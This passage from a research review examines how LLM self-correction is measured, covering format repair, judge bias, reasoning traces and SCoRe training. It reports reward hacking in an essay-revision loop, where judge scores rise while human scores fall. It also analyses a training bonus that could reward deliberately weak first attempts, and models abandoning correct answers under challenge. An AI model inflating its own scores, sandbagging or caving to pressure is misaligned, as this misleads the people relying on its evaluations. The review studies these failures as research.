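| 0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | +1.3 | −10.3 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
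| 2B, MMLU | −5.3 | +0.4 | −5.7 | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| 4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −0.3 | −6.5 | +1.0 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| 0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | +4.4 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −4.7 | +0.7 |

In the first three rows, the change of sign comes from format. The old prompts often led to unreadable revised answers, which made self-correction look harmful. With the new prompts, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers, so self-correction looked helpful. The last row doesn't fit this explanation because its content effect changed sign. That figure may be unreliable, since the old grading program for multiple choice sometimes took a stray letter from unfinished reasoning as the answer.

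Small changes to the review prompt had a similar effect. With Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, the standard review prompt produced a format gain of 10.5 points, and a terse version produced a gain of 11.5. A version that encouraged the model to rework every option produced a format loss of 1 point, because more of the revisions ran out of tokens. The content effect stayed within half a point of zero with all three prompts. On this test, the choice of review prompt determined whether self-correction appeared to work, although it hardly affected which readable answers the model changed.

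### Forcing a readable answer

Chen and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the content part. It uses only questions with two readable answers, and the revision itself affects which questions qualify. A clinical trial would have the same problem if it analysed only the patients who were well enough to attend the final visit. If a model writes more when it changes its answer, it may run out of tokens more often in those cases, and the content part would miss them. An unreadable first answer followed by a readable correct one can also hide a real change of answer.

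To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both answers and added a short ending, such as "Final answer (a single letter):". They then restricted the model's next token to the option letters, or to digits for arithmetic, which made every answer readable. They did this for 14 of the 29 combinations. If the format explanation is right, this should move the total change towards the content effect.

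For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the apparent gain shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. This closed 67 percent of the gap between the original gain and the content effect, which was 0.8 points. The paper counts eight combinations with at least 8 percent unreadable first answers, but only six in its results table meet that threshold. Across those six, the median share of the gap closed was 71 percent, with a range of 55 to 85. The two cases that the paper reports as closing completely had fewer unreadable answers.

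The remaining gap, about 5 points for both the 4B and 9B models on MMLU, could be a real improvement that the content part missed. It could also come from the forced ending, which makes a new request to the model rather than just reading its old answer. Or some first answers may have stopped in the middle of the reasoning. Forcing a letter at that point produces something close to a guess, while a second pass gives the model room to finish. That improvement would come from the additional tokens and wouldn't require a useful critique.

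An earlier, simpler test suggests that many unreadable answers only needed finishing. Chen and colleagues added "Therefore, my final answer is" to unreadable first answers from the old prompts and let the model continue for up to 32 tokens. For Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, this produced the right answer in 63.5 percent of cases, compared with 19.2 percent for the full two-round revision. But on MMLU and CommonSenseQA, revision recovered more right answers than the added phrase did. Chen and colleagues adjusted the grading of this test after seeing some of its failures, so they treat it as exploratory.

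After seeing their first results, they also added a rule excluding any combination in which 25 percent or more of the first or revised answers were unreadable. The rule removed only 2 of 31 combinations, so it probably had little influence on the overall pattern, but the evidence would have been stronger if they had fixed the rule in advance.

The evidence on much larger models is weaker. Four of the five combinations with Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra break the 25 percent rule, and one test set has only 153 of the planned 200 questions because a free service withdrew access to Hy3 partway through. Only 51 to 74 percent of questions had two readable answers, so the content effect of exactly zero excludes between a quarter and a half of the questions. The excluded questions may well be the ones that needed the longest reasoning.

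### A benchmark baseline below chance

Unreadable first answers might also explain the largest gain in CorrectBench. On the science questions of GPQA, Tie and colleagues report an average of 18.56 percent with the plain prompt and 40.69 percent with Self-Refine. The plain-prompt score is below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among the four options.

Six of the nine models scored below 25 percent with the plain prompt. Qwen2.5-72B scored 9.9 percent, only slightly above the 7.5 percent scored by a version a tenth of its size, and GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o. CorrectBench drew about 100 questions from each test set, and random guessing on that many questions would produce a score of 10 percent or lower less than once in a thousand attempts. Attractive wrong options can lead a model to score below chance. But Llama 3.1 8B scored 9.7 percent here, while a vote among answers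 from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 31 percent on GPQA in the study of error localisation described earlier.

If the models saw the options, many first answers were probably unreadable. The first answers scored 18.56 percent, so if the readable ones were right at least 25 percent of the time, at most about 74 percent were readable (0.74 × 25 ≈ 18.5). If 54 percent of the first answers were unreadable and Self-Refine made all of them readable, the score would rise to about 40.7 percent without any improvement in the model's choices.

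But Tie and colleagues don't state whether the models saw the options. Without the options, guessing would score close to zero, and 18.56 percent would be an unremarkable result on hard open-ended questions. The paper also doesn't report how many answers were unreadable. Human evaluators judged ambiguous or incomplete replies, with GPT-4o as an additional judge. They could have credited a right answer in the wrong format, but not a reply that ended before reaching an answer. The baseline is therefore a reason to suspect format repair, but it doesn't prove it.

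RCI, another method in the benchmark, gained only 1.4 points on GPQA, which counts against a simple format explanation. In RCI, the model is prompted to find problems and then improve its answer, and the final prompt repeats the format instruction, so RCI should have recovered unreadable answers too. However, the printed version of that prompt specifies "a single numerical number", which would not suit most science questions and might have kept some answers unreadable.

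Self-Refine also differs from the plain prompt before any critique, because its first prompt in CorrectBench contains nine worked examples, written as short Python programs, and the plain prompt contains none. The examples did not always help. When asked for the degree of a polynomial, one model wrote a program that counted cars in a parking lot, apparently copied from an example, and judged the program correct when reviewing it. Because the first prompts differ, the 22 points combine the effects of the examples, the revision and any format repair. To separate these effects, the experimenters would have to score Self-Refine's first answers and count the readable answers before and after revision.

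## Blind scoring of revised answers

Essays, dialogue and research reports have no answer key, so a person or a model has to judge them. The judge may favour a revision because it is longer, because of its position in a pair, or because it resembles the judge's own writing. If the judge can see the critique, it may also reward the reviser for following it, whether or not the advice was good.

### A judge inside the revision loop

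Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested what happens when the judge takes part in the revising. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored each of 23 human-written college application essays from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and a second copy rewrote it. The researchers also ran the experiment with GPT-4. They varied whether the judge and the writer saw one or three earlier rounds, which produced 92 series of essays per model.

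Three human annotators then scored each essay using the same rubric, and no annotator saw two essays from the same series. A separate copy of the model also scored each essay without access to the earlier drafts or feedback.

With GPT-3.5, the scores inside the loop rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. This is reward hacking, in which a measure of quality improves while the quality itself does not. The separate copy's scores stayed close to the human scores, so GPT-3.5's general preferences in essays can't explain the inflation. The annotators saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in later rounds.

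In one GPT-3.5 series, a small revision was enough to raise an essay's score. The judge gave the essay, about leading a school speaking team, 5 points for detail, with feedback that it lacked vivid sensory descriptions. The writer mostly reworded it, for example changing "The wind was howling so loudly" to "The wind howled loudly". The judge then gave it 8 for detail and praised its vivid sensory descriptions. Later, the detail score fell from 9 to 7 between two identical versions, so single scores are also noisy.

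The gap between loop scores and human scores was clear when the judge and writer were given the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when the numbers differed. Pan and colleagues conclude that shared context encourages reward hacking. With 23 essays per setting, they could have missed a smaller gap, but the result suggests that giving a judge the earlier drafts isn't always enough to inflate its scores.

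### Self-bias and selection

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own output. They define self-bias as

self-bias = average of (model's own score − true score)

In one test, models translated 100 sentences from Yoruba into English, listed the errors in their translations and revised them. A model kept a revision only if it gave the revision a higher score. Scores ran from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation. A graduate student checked the results by scoring 50 of each model's translations from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth round.

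| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human scores did not measurably improve for any of the three models. GPT-3.5's self-bias grew least, but it had started close to the maximum of 25.

In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice as "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". The correct meaning was that the mice were four months old and no longer diabetic. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but did not fix the errors. The score GPT-4 gave its own translation rose from −11 to 0, while the human score was −11 before and after the revisions. When a program with access to a reference translation identified the errors, GPT-4 fixed most of them, and the human score rose to −1.

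The models in this experiment saw only the latest draft or feedback, so self-bias can grow without a long shared history. Part of the growth probably comes from keeping the version with the highest rating. Suppose ten revisions leave the quality of a translation unchanged, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the 11 ratings, including the original's, will be about 4.8 points too high on average. A fresh rating of the same translation would tend to be lower, through regression to the mean.

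The researchers found that self-bias also grew when models selected among samples without revising them. LLaMA2-7B's self-bias was 8.8 points with one translation per sentence and 20.9 when it picked the one it rated highest out of 32. Selection can't explain the bias that was present before the first revision. An experimenter can avoid the bias that selection adds by having the final text scored again by a judge that didn't help choose it.

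According to an automatic measure, the translations became more fluent and easier to understand, but no more accurate. A judge who is asked only which text reads better could therefore correctly prefer the revision, so the scoring instructions have to specify which kind of quality matters.

### Telling the judge that a text is a revision

A direct test for bias is to keep the text the same and change only what the judge is told about it. *Justice or Prejudice?* and *BiasScope* (2026) use the term "refinement-aware bias" for a change in score caused by telling the judge that a text has been revised.

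In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a note to answers from nine test sets saying that the response had been carefully revised and professionally refined. Llama 3.1 8B then scored the same answers an average of 0.78 points higher out of 10 (range 0.41 to 1.15). For comparison, the content effect that Kim and colleagues measured on WritingBench is equivalent to about 0.18 points on this scale. Stronger judges seem less susceptible. Averaged over five kinds of favourable cue, including this note, Llama's scores rose by 0.24 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.02.

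A more neutral label can have the opposite effect. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and a randomly chosen low earlier score. This lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, but Llama 3.3 70B's by only 0.03. For one story, chosen because the effect was strong, GPT-4.1's average was 5.00 with no label, 4.80 when the prompt only called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also gave the earlier score.

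An earlier score can therefore make a loop reject good revisions. With the added information, the share of texts that Claude scored at or above the acceptance threshold of 4 fell by 22 percentage points. Warning the judge to ignore the information did not reliably help. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. But in a separate test on classifying marketing messages, the warning prevented a measurable loss of accuracy. Leaving the information out is simpler and doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction.

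Showing judges the earlier draft can also change their scores. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had six models score refined answers with and without the refinement history. Four gave higher scores with the history (Claude 3.5 went from 7.51 to 7.68), and two gave lower ones (GPT-4o went from 7.44 to 7.20). Bias may not explain all of these changes, because an earlier draft gives the judge something to compare the answer with.

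A judge's explanation may not reveal that a label influenced it, so reading the explanation is a poor way to check for that influence. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two answers in 100 pairs. It chose the first answer in 72 percent of pairs when the prompt dated that answer to 2025 and the other to 1950, and in 42 percent when they swapped the dates. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the shares were 58 and 42 percent. Neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons. However, the gap between 1950 and 2025 is much more suggestive than the gap between a draft and a revision, and age can matter for factual answers.

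A document's filename can affect the score a model gives it. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three current models score the same four documents under six filenames, some of which named a person or an AI model as the source. For a single document, the average score differed between filenames by up to 0.39 points out of 10 with GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.68 with Gemini 4 Argon and 0.85 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Popov suggests scrambling such information before scoring.

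### Order, length and style

Even with labels removed, the order, length and style of the texts can still influence a judge. Order is the easiest to control, because an experimenter can randomise it or show each pair both ways round. When Ye and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, ChatGPT chose the same answer in only 57 percent of pairs, and the other five judges did so in 76 to 83 percent. Without a swap, the judges repeated their choice in 86 to 93 percent of pairs.

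The evidence on length is mixed. In the same study, lengthening the weaker answer left the judges' choices unchanged in 88 to 98 percent of pairs. Some judges favoured long answers, while others penalised excessive length. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, light padding raised Llama's scores by only 0.04 to 0.32 points, and *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) also reports a minimal effect. But a real revision may add whole paragraphs, a larger change than light padding. Hiding the labels does not remove any effect of length, so it is worth checking whether the revisions still win when both texts are about the same length.

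Style is harder to control. In the paper *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased another system's translations without trying to improve them. Quality fell on an automatic measure, but all three models overrated the translations more after paraphrasing them. If a model revises a text written by a person, a judge from the same model family may therefore prefer the revision partly because its style is familiar. When the model also wrote the first draft, both versions have much of its style, so the revision's advantage is probably smaller.

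Current models also differ in how they score their own family's writing. In a second experiment, Popov had the three judges score 90 texts written by Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with no author named. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how well each model wrote, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points too high and GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own 0.34 too high, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 too low. When judges scored their own family's texts, naming that family as the source instead of a rival added only 0.02 to 0.16 points. Hiding the author's name therefore leaves most of the preference in place, and using judges from several model families is a better safeguard.

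### A blinded test with human judges

Kim and colleagues used human judges to check their results on critics trained with TAISCORE. For each of 50 sampled WritingBench prompts, three annotators saw the instruction and two responses in random order, without the system names, training conditions or automatic scores. Each annotator chose the better response or declared a tie, and the majority vote decided the result. In the table, each model is a version of Qwen3-8B.

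| First model | Second model | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the TAISCORE critic | Untrained | 42 | 5 | 3 |
| Trained with the TAISCORE critic | Trained with an off-the-shelf critic | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| Trained in alternation with its critic | Trained with the TAISCORE critic | 36 | 8 | 5 |

Each of the last two comparisons leaves out one prompt on which the annotators reached no majority.

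Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts, and annotators then compared the trained model's responses with the untrained model's. The result is far too lopsided to be chance, and labels can't have influenced the annotators, who saw none. This is good evidence that the training improved the model's writing. But the annotators didn't compare revisions with the first drafts they came from, and the evidence that a critique improved a particular draft comes from an automatic evaluator.

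The study also used model judges during training. The judge that selected revisions for training Qwen3-8B received the draft and the revision in random order, without the critique. The judge that scored critiques for TAISCORE needed the critique, since part of its job was to decide whether the revision followed it. This scoring could teach a critic to give advice that is easy to follow in visible ways. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample and agreed with the original judge on 77.9 percent of pairs in which both had a preference. But Claude also received the critiques, so the agreement doesn't rule out bias from seeing them.

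Several annotators are necessary because people disagree even when the rules are explicit. In Weatherhead and colleagues' experiment on trick questions, two graduate students checked a sample of the questions against fixed criteria. Their agreement before discussion was only moderate (kappa = 0.55). Some disagreements arose because one student had misread a question or missed that it copied a published one. A second annotator can catch such mistakes, which blinding would not have prevented.

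### Who can be blinded

How much an experimenter can hide differs between the scorer, the analyst and the revising model.

| Role | What an experimenter can hide | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Which text is the revision, the critique, earlier scores and the condition | Length, style and content |
| Analyst | Which condition each set of scores came from | The pattern of scores |
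| Revising model | Who wrote the draft, and whether the critique is real or a placebo | The request to revise |

To blind a scorer, an experimenter has to remove traces of revision from the text, such as an opening line that announces an improved version or a closing list of changes. A model judge also needs a new conversation for each decision. Asking human scorers to guess which text is the revision is a useful check, but a high success rate could mean that traces remain or only that the scorers assumed the better text was the revision.

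If the conditions are labelled only A, B and C, an analyst can decide which answers to exclude and which statistical test to use before learning what the letters stand for. This prevents the analyst from choosing rules that favour the expected result, even when a program scores the answers.

An experimenter can't conceal from the model that it is revising, because the prompt contains the instruction to revise. But the experimenter can present the draft without naming its author and give real and placebo critiques the same introduction. The model may still recognise its own style or detect that a shuffled critique doesn't match the draft. Any statement about authorship in the prompt should also be the same in every condition, because in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, models corrected a claim more often when it appeared to be somebody else's.

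## Reasoning traces and models trained to revise

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long trace of their working before they answer, and often reconsider within it. A model might calculate 15 km/h for the cyclist, write "Wait, the ride out took longer", and reach 13.3 km/h before answering the user.

All of this happens in one output, so an experimenter has no second prompt to reword and no separate critique to replace with a placebo. In most studies, researchers therefore read finished traces and count what the models did. They mainly use open models, because some companies release only a summary of their models' traces.

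### The first candidate answer and the final one

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked for places in reasoning traces where a model kept going after reaching an answer. They used a language model to go through each trace line by line and identify every line that stated an answer or left only a trivial step to it. Human annotators checked 426 of these candidate answers and accepted 94 percent. Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidates a reflection. They analysed 3,427 traces from each of eight models, on five sets of competition mathematics problems.

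Over 90 percent of reflections ended with the answer the model already had, or with another right one. Reflections that turned a wrong answer into a right one usually made up less than 2 percent. These shares make correction look rarer than it is, partly because the method counted plain restatements as reflections. If a model wrote "so it is 204" and then "the answer is 204", the method counted one reflection. The shares also include cases where the first candidate was right and there was nothing to correct.

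Comparing the first candidate with the final answer avoids both problems. These are averages over the five test sets for five of the models:

| Model | First candidate right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Tokens up to first candidate | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 7,189 | 3,114 |
| Magistral Small | 82.0 | 85.0 | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 7,918 | 3,305 |
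| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 5,061 | 894 |

Across all eight models, reasoning after the first candidate answer added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. That is a small gain for so many tokens, but it can remove a large share of the remaining errors. On Math500, Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 7.8 percent for the first candidate to 2.6 percent for the final answer, a drop of two thirds.

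Some of this gain may be format repair. The annotators rejected 6 percent of the candidates, which is more than the whole gain. If the extraction sometimes treated an incomplete answer as the first candidate, the complete answer later in the trace would look like a correction. The gain averaged 6.0 points on Olympiad Bench, where an answer can be an expression or have several parts, but only 0.6 and 2.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers, where every answer is a whole number. The problems also differ in other ways, so this difference suggests format repair but doesn't establish it.

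In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers during generation and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. Accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent, about as expected from the finished traces, and token use fell by 30 percent. Continuing past the first candidate therefore helps a little, though the gain could come from the checking itself or just from the extra tokens.

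The method's main limitation is that it only measures revisions made after the first candidate answer. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote about 12,300 tokens before that answer and 3,700 after it. A model that drops a wrong equation halfway through those 12,300 tokens has corrected itself, but this counts as part of the first try. The results therefore show that models seldom overturn an answer once they have stated it, but not how often they correct their reasoning before stating it.

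### Why wrong answers contain more reflection

In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in traces from two small DeepSeek-R1 models. On AIME problems, traces that ended in a wrong answer were longer and contained more of these words, and accuracy fell as the count rose. They conclude that excessive reflection traps models in unproductive and often incorrect exploration.

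But they also found that the count rises with the difficulty of the test set, and difficulty alone can produce the whole pattern. Suppose reflection words have no effect on a model's answers, and the model uses 10 of them on each of 50 easy questions and 40 on each of 50 hard ones. If it gets 45 of the easy questions and 5 of the hard ones right, its right answers contain 13 reflection words on average and its wrong answers contain 37.

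Comparing several traces for the same question would remove differences between questions, but some confounding would remain. A trace that happens to contain an early mistake is more likely to fail, and the mistake also gives the model more reasons to write "wait".

Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easier problems. DeepSeek-R1-0528 stated 6.3 candidate answers per trace on Math500 and 3.0 on the harder AIME 2025. This appears to contradict Yu and colleagues, but the two studies count different things. On a hard problem, a model can write "wait" many times before it has any candidate answer, which is further evidence that much of the reconsidering happens in the part of the trace where Kang and colleagues did not look for it.

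Yu and colleagues then trained the models with penalties for reflection words and length. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs became 53 percent shorter, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's outputs became 35 percent shorter, and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. So these models could do without much of their reflection. The smaller model still needed some of its thinking, since making it skip thinking entirely lowered its accuracy by 12.8 points. The accuracy gains don't show that the reflection was harmful, because the training also rewarded right answers on mathematics problems. Testing that would require a control with the same training but no reflection penalty.

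### Resampling from a partial trace

A stronger design is to intervene in the trace. In the cyclist example, an experimenter cuts the trace just before "Wait" and has the model give a final answer from there 100 times. The share of right answers is the pass rate before the reflection. The experimenter then puts the reflection back, cuts the trace after it, and draws another 100 answers. The question and the earlier reasoning are the same both times, so neither can explain a difference between the two pass rates.

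Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, did this with small DeepSeek-R1 models on AIME 2025, cutting each trace wherever the model had written "Wait". The pass rate usually changed little from one cut to the next, but it sometimes fell, and in a few cases it rose a great deal. An average over all reflections would hide these differences.

Three things limit what the measurement can show.

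- It covers only traces that ended in a right answer. If a model starts with a 30 percent chance of success and succeeds, its pass rate must have climbed at some point, even if the average change over all traces was zero.
- With 100 answers per cut, the difference between two pass rates near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, so many of the small rises and falls could be noise.
- The text between two cuts contains ordinary reasoning as well as the reflection. There was no arm in which the model continued for the same number of tokens without reconsidering.

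That missing arm is the counterpart of a placebo critique. An experimenter could prevent the model from writing "Wait" and let it continue for the same length, or insert neutral text. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), an experiment on how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", took the second approach. It compared a sentence about intent with a neutral sentence about careful reasoning, both 26 tokens long. An earlier run used a 16-token neutral sentence, and the paper reports it separately because the lengths didn't match.

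Wolf and colleagues also added reflections themselves. They had a model answer, appended "Wait", let it write up to 100 or 1,000 more tokens, and then estimated its pass rate from 20 new answers. On some problems, the rate rose from below 5 percent to nearly 100 percent within a few rounds. A fresh sample from the original position would almost never have solved these problems, so something in the added text raised the rate. On other problems, the rate stayed the same or fell.

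Their theory explains why it should matter where a model finds its error. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. An attempt succeeds about 1.2 percent of the time (0.8 to the 20th power), so blind resampling needs 87 attempts on average. In the theory, each time the model flags a step as wrong, the odds of repeating that step fall by a fixed factor. If the model often flags the earliest wrong step, it also avoids everything that would have followed from it, and the number of attempts needed grows polynomially with solution length instead of exponentially. If it flags only steps in the second half, its chance of getting the first step right can stay unchanged through 1,024 failed attempts (2 to the power of 20/2).

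The proof assumes that the model doesn't go back to an approach it has rejected, but real models do. With ordinary random sampling, 48 percent of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's failed traces contained such a loop, compared with 28 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model. Copying may be part of the cause. Gu and colleagues examined Qwen3-14B as it wrote successive solutions and found attention patterns in which the model refers back to earlier text and continues it in the same way, whether the earlier solutions were right or wrong.

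### Forcing a model to think longer

An experimenter can also make a model reconsider at the point where it would have stopped thinking. In budget forcing, a program replaces the model's end-of-thinking marker with "Wait", as many times as the experimenter wants.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried this on three small DeepSeek-R1 models in *Does Thinking More always Help?*. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2 percent with its usual 385 tokens of thinking. Forcing it to think longer raised accuracy to 87.3 percent at 1,100 tokens, but accuracy fell to 70.3 percent by about 16,000 tokens. Splitting about 16,000 tokens across separate traces and taking a vote gave about 92 percent, 10.1 points more than ordinary thinking.

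The resulting 22-point lead for voting overstates its advantage, because nobody has to force a model to think for that long. Voting beat the peak of forced thinking by only about 5 points and used roughly 15 times as many tokens. A fair comparison at 1,100 tokens would be between forced thinking and a vote among about three ordinary traces.

Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain an illusion. They found that forced thinking makes a model's answers more varied, and they argue that the model sometimes reaches the right answer by luck as a result. In their mathematical illustration, more variation helps when the answers are centred far from the right one. That fits hard problems better than GSM8K, where the model was already right 82 percent of the time. There, more randomness should spoil more answers than it repairs, so a rise of 5 points needs another explanation, such as useful checking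 or more working on problems the model had rushed. Added randomness more plausibly explains the later decline.

Other experiments found less benefit. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that budget forcing did worse than normal sampling in almost all cases with models of the same family, and suggests that forcing encourages second-guessing in models that already check their work. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that forcing made little difference to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and could lower the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter one.

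The cue itself seems to matter. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a specially trained token. The new token improved accuracy more than "Wait" did in cases where "Wait" had helped, but it brought no significant benefit in the others. Both cues make the model continue thinking, so extra thinking alone probably doesn't account for the difference.

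### SCoRe and the gain between attempts

Models that rarely correct themselves when asked can perhaps be trained to do so. The best-known early attempt is SCoRe, from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). They trained Google's Gemini models to answer twice, with a prompt between the two answers that began "There might be an error in the solution above". In one example, the trained model first calculated 192 modulo 7 as 1, then corrected this to 3.

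Training for two attempts can raise the second score in several ways, and each calls for its own control.

| What the model may have learned | Control |
|---|---|
| To answer better at first | Have the old and new models revise the same first answers |
| To leave answers alone | Compare with a model that always repeats its first answer |
| To hold back at first | Compare first answers with those of a model trained as long to answer once |
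| To detect errors | Test whether it changes wrong answers more often than right ones to the same question |

Kumar and colleagues had already found that simpler training failed. They collected pairs of attempts at competition mathematics problems from Gemini 1.5 Flash and trained the model to imitate selected pairs. STaR used the model's own successful corrections, while Pair-SFT matched wrong answers with right ones sampled separately. The last two columns give shares of all problems, not of the wrong or right answers.

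| Training | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with pairs where both were right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with pairs where both were right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

The training mostly taught the model to leave its answers alone. In the last row, it neither repaired nor damaged a single answer.

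SCoRe uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards the model for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to the original model's. The penalty is meant to prevent the model from just improving its first answer and repeating it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

The paper reports an improvement of 15.6 points on mathematics and 9.1 on HumanEval. These figures are the difference between the trained and untrained models in how much their scores changed from the first attempt to the second. The untrained model lost 11.2 points on mathematics at its second attempt, so an improvement of 15.6 means that the trained model gained 4.4. A model that always repeated its first answer would have improved by 11.2 points on this measure without correcting anything. The 4.4-point gain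 is still evidence of revision, since neither repeating the first answer nor, on average, resampling can produce it.

Holding the first answers fixed helps show how much of such a gain comes from detecting errors. Kumar and colleagues did this with a model trained on a fixed set of corrections. The model became better at correcting the original model's answers but much worse at correcting its own. Kumar told VentureBeat, in *DeepMind's SCoRe shows LLMs can use their internal knowledge*, that such a model may be able to fix the old model's mistakes but not detect its own. SCoRe therefore trains on the model's own current answers.

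The progress bonus creates the opposite risk, since a model can earn it by starting badly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point on each attempt and going from wrong to right earns a bonus. Two right answers earn 2 points, while a wrong one followed by a right one earns 1 plus the bonus. If the bonus is above 1, the model scores higher by holding back on its first attempt, unless some other part of the training prevents it. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's first attempts with the answers of a model trained for single answers, but not by measuring the rise in accuracy between attempts.

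Kumar and colleagues also report that using some samples for corrections worked better than using all of them for separate first answers. This supports trained revision, but the comparison holds the number of samples equal, not the number of tokens. A fair comparison would also take the separate answers from the model that answers best in one attempt, which may not be the one trained to revise.

### What later training changed

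Kang and colleagues tested whether models learn to correct themselves by imitating reasoning traces. They cut traces at each candidate answer from the first to the sixth, and trained two small models on each version with the same number of tokens. Models trained on traces with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on traces with one. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first candidates and only 0.3 from what came after them.

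Training on more examples of successful correction made no difference either. Llama 3.1 8B followed a wrong candidate with a right one 5.0 percent of the time when none of the training traces contained a correction, and 5.3 percent of the time when all of them did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 4.1 to 3.6 percent.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of the first candidate answer by 7.7 points and the gain from later reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. The models had fewer errors left to repair after training, so a nearly unchanged gain from reflection means they repaired a somewhat larger share of them. Still, nearly all the improvement came before the first candidate answer, and some of it may be due to the models learning to correct errors earlier in the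 trace.

These models trained on whole traces or final answers. Training a model directly to revise can do more. The ByteDance programming model, trained this way, beat parallel sampling using the same number of tokens. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, tried to teach the judgement itself. They first put 327 questions to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, then showed each model's recorded answer to 17 challengers, most of them other models, which argued against it. This is correction with outside input, but keeping the first answers fixed makes it a clean test of what a model does next.

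When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 53.3 percent of the time and Gemma 25.1 percent. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 84.1 percent of the time and Gemma 93.2 percent. Together, these results show that the models, especially Gemma, mostly gave in to the challenger, although the second pair of figures alone would look like excellent self-correction. Versions trained with SCoRe or simply for accuracy gave better first answers but abandoned correct ones about as often as before.

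In Abbasloo and Cheng's method, a model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, judges whether the opposing answer is right, and then answers again. Training rewards the two answers and the judgement but not the opposing argument, so the model has no incentive to argue weakly. It also equally penalises abandoning a right answer and rejecting a correct challenge. Against eleven leading models, Qwen trained this way abandoned its right answers 25 percentage points less often, on average, than the conventionally trained versions, and Gemma 36 points less often.

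A model could produce that result just by sticking to its first answers. Final-answer accuracy, Abbasloo and Cheng's main measure, is more informative because it also counts cases where the model should have changed its answer. They report that the method improved final-answer accuracy without lowering first-answer accuracy.

Under their scoring, a model gains nothing by deliberately getting its first answer wrong. It earns 2.4 points if its first answer, its ruling and its final answer are all right. After a wrong first answer, it can earn at most 2.4 points if the opposing answer is also wrong, and at most 1.4 if the opposing answer is right.

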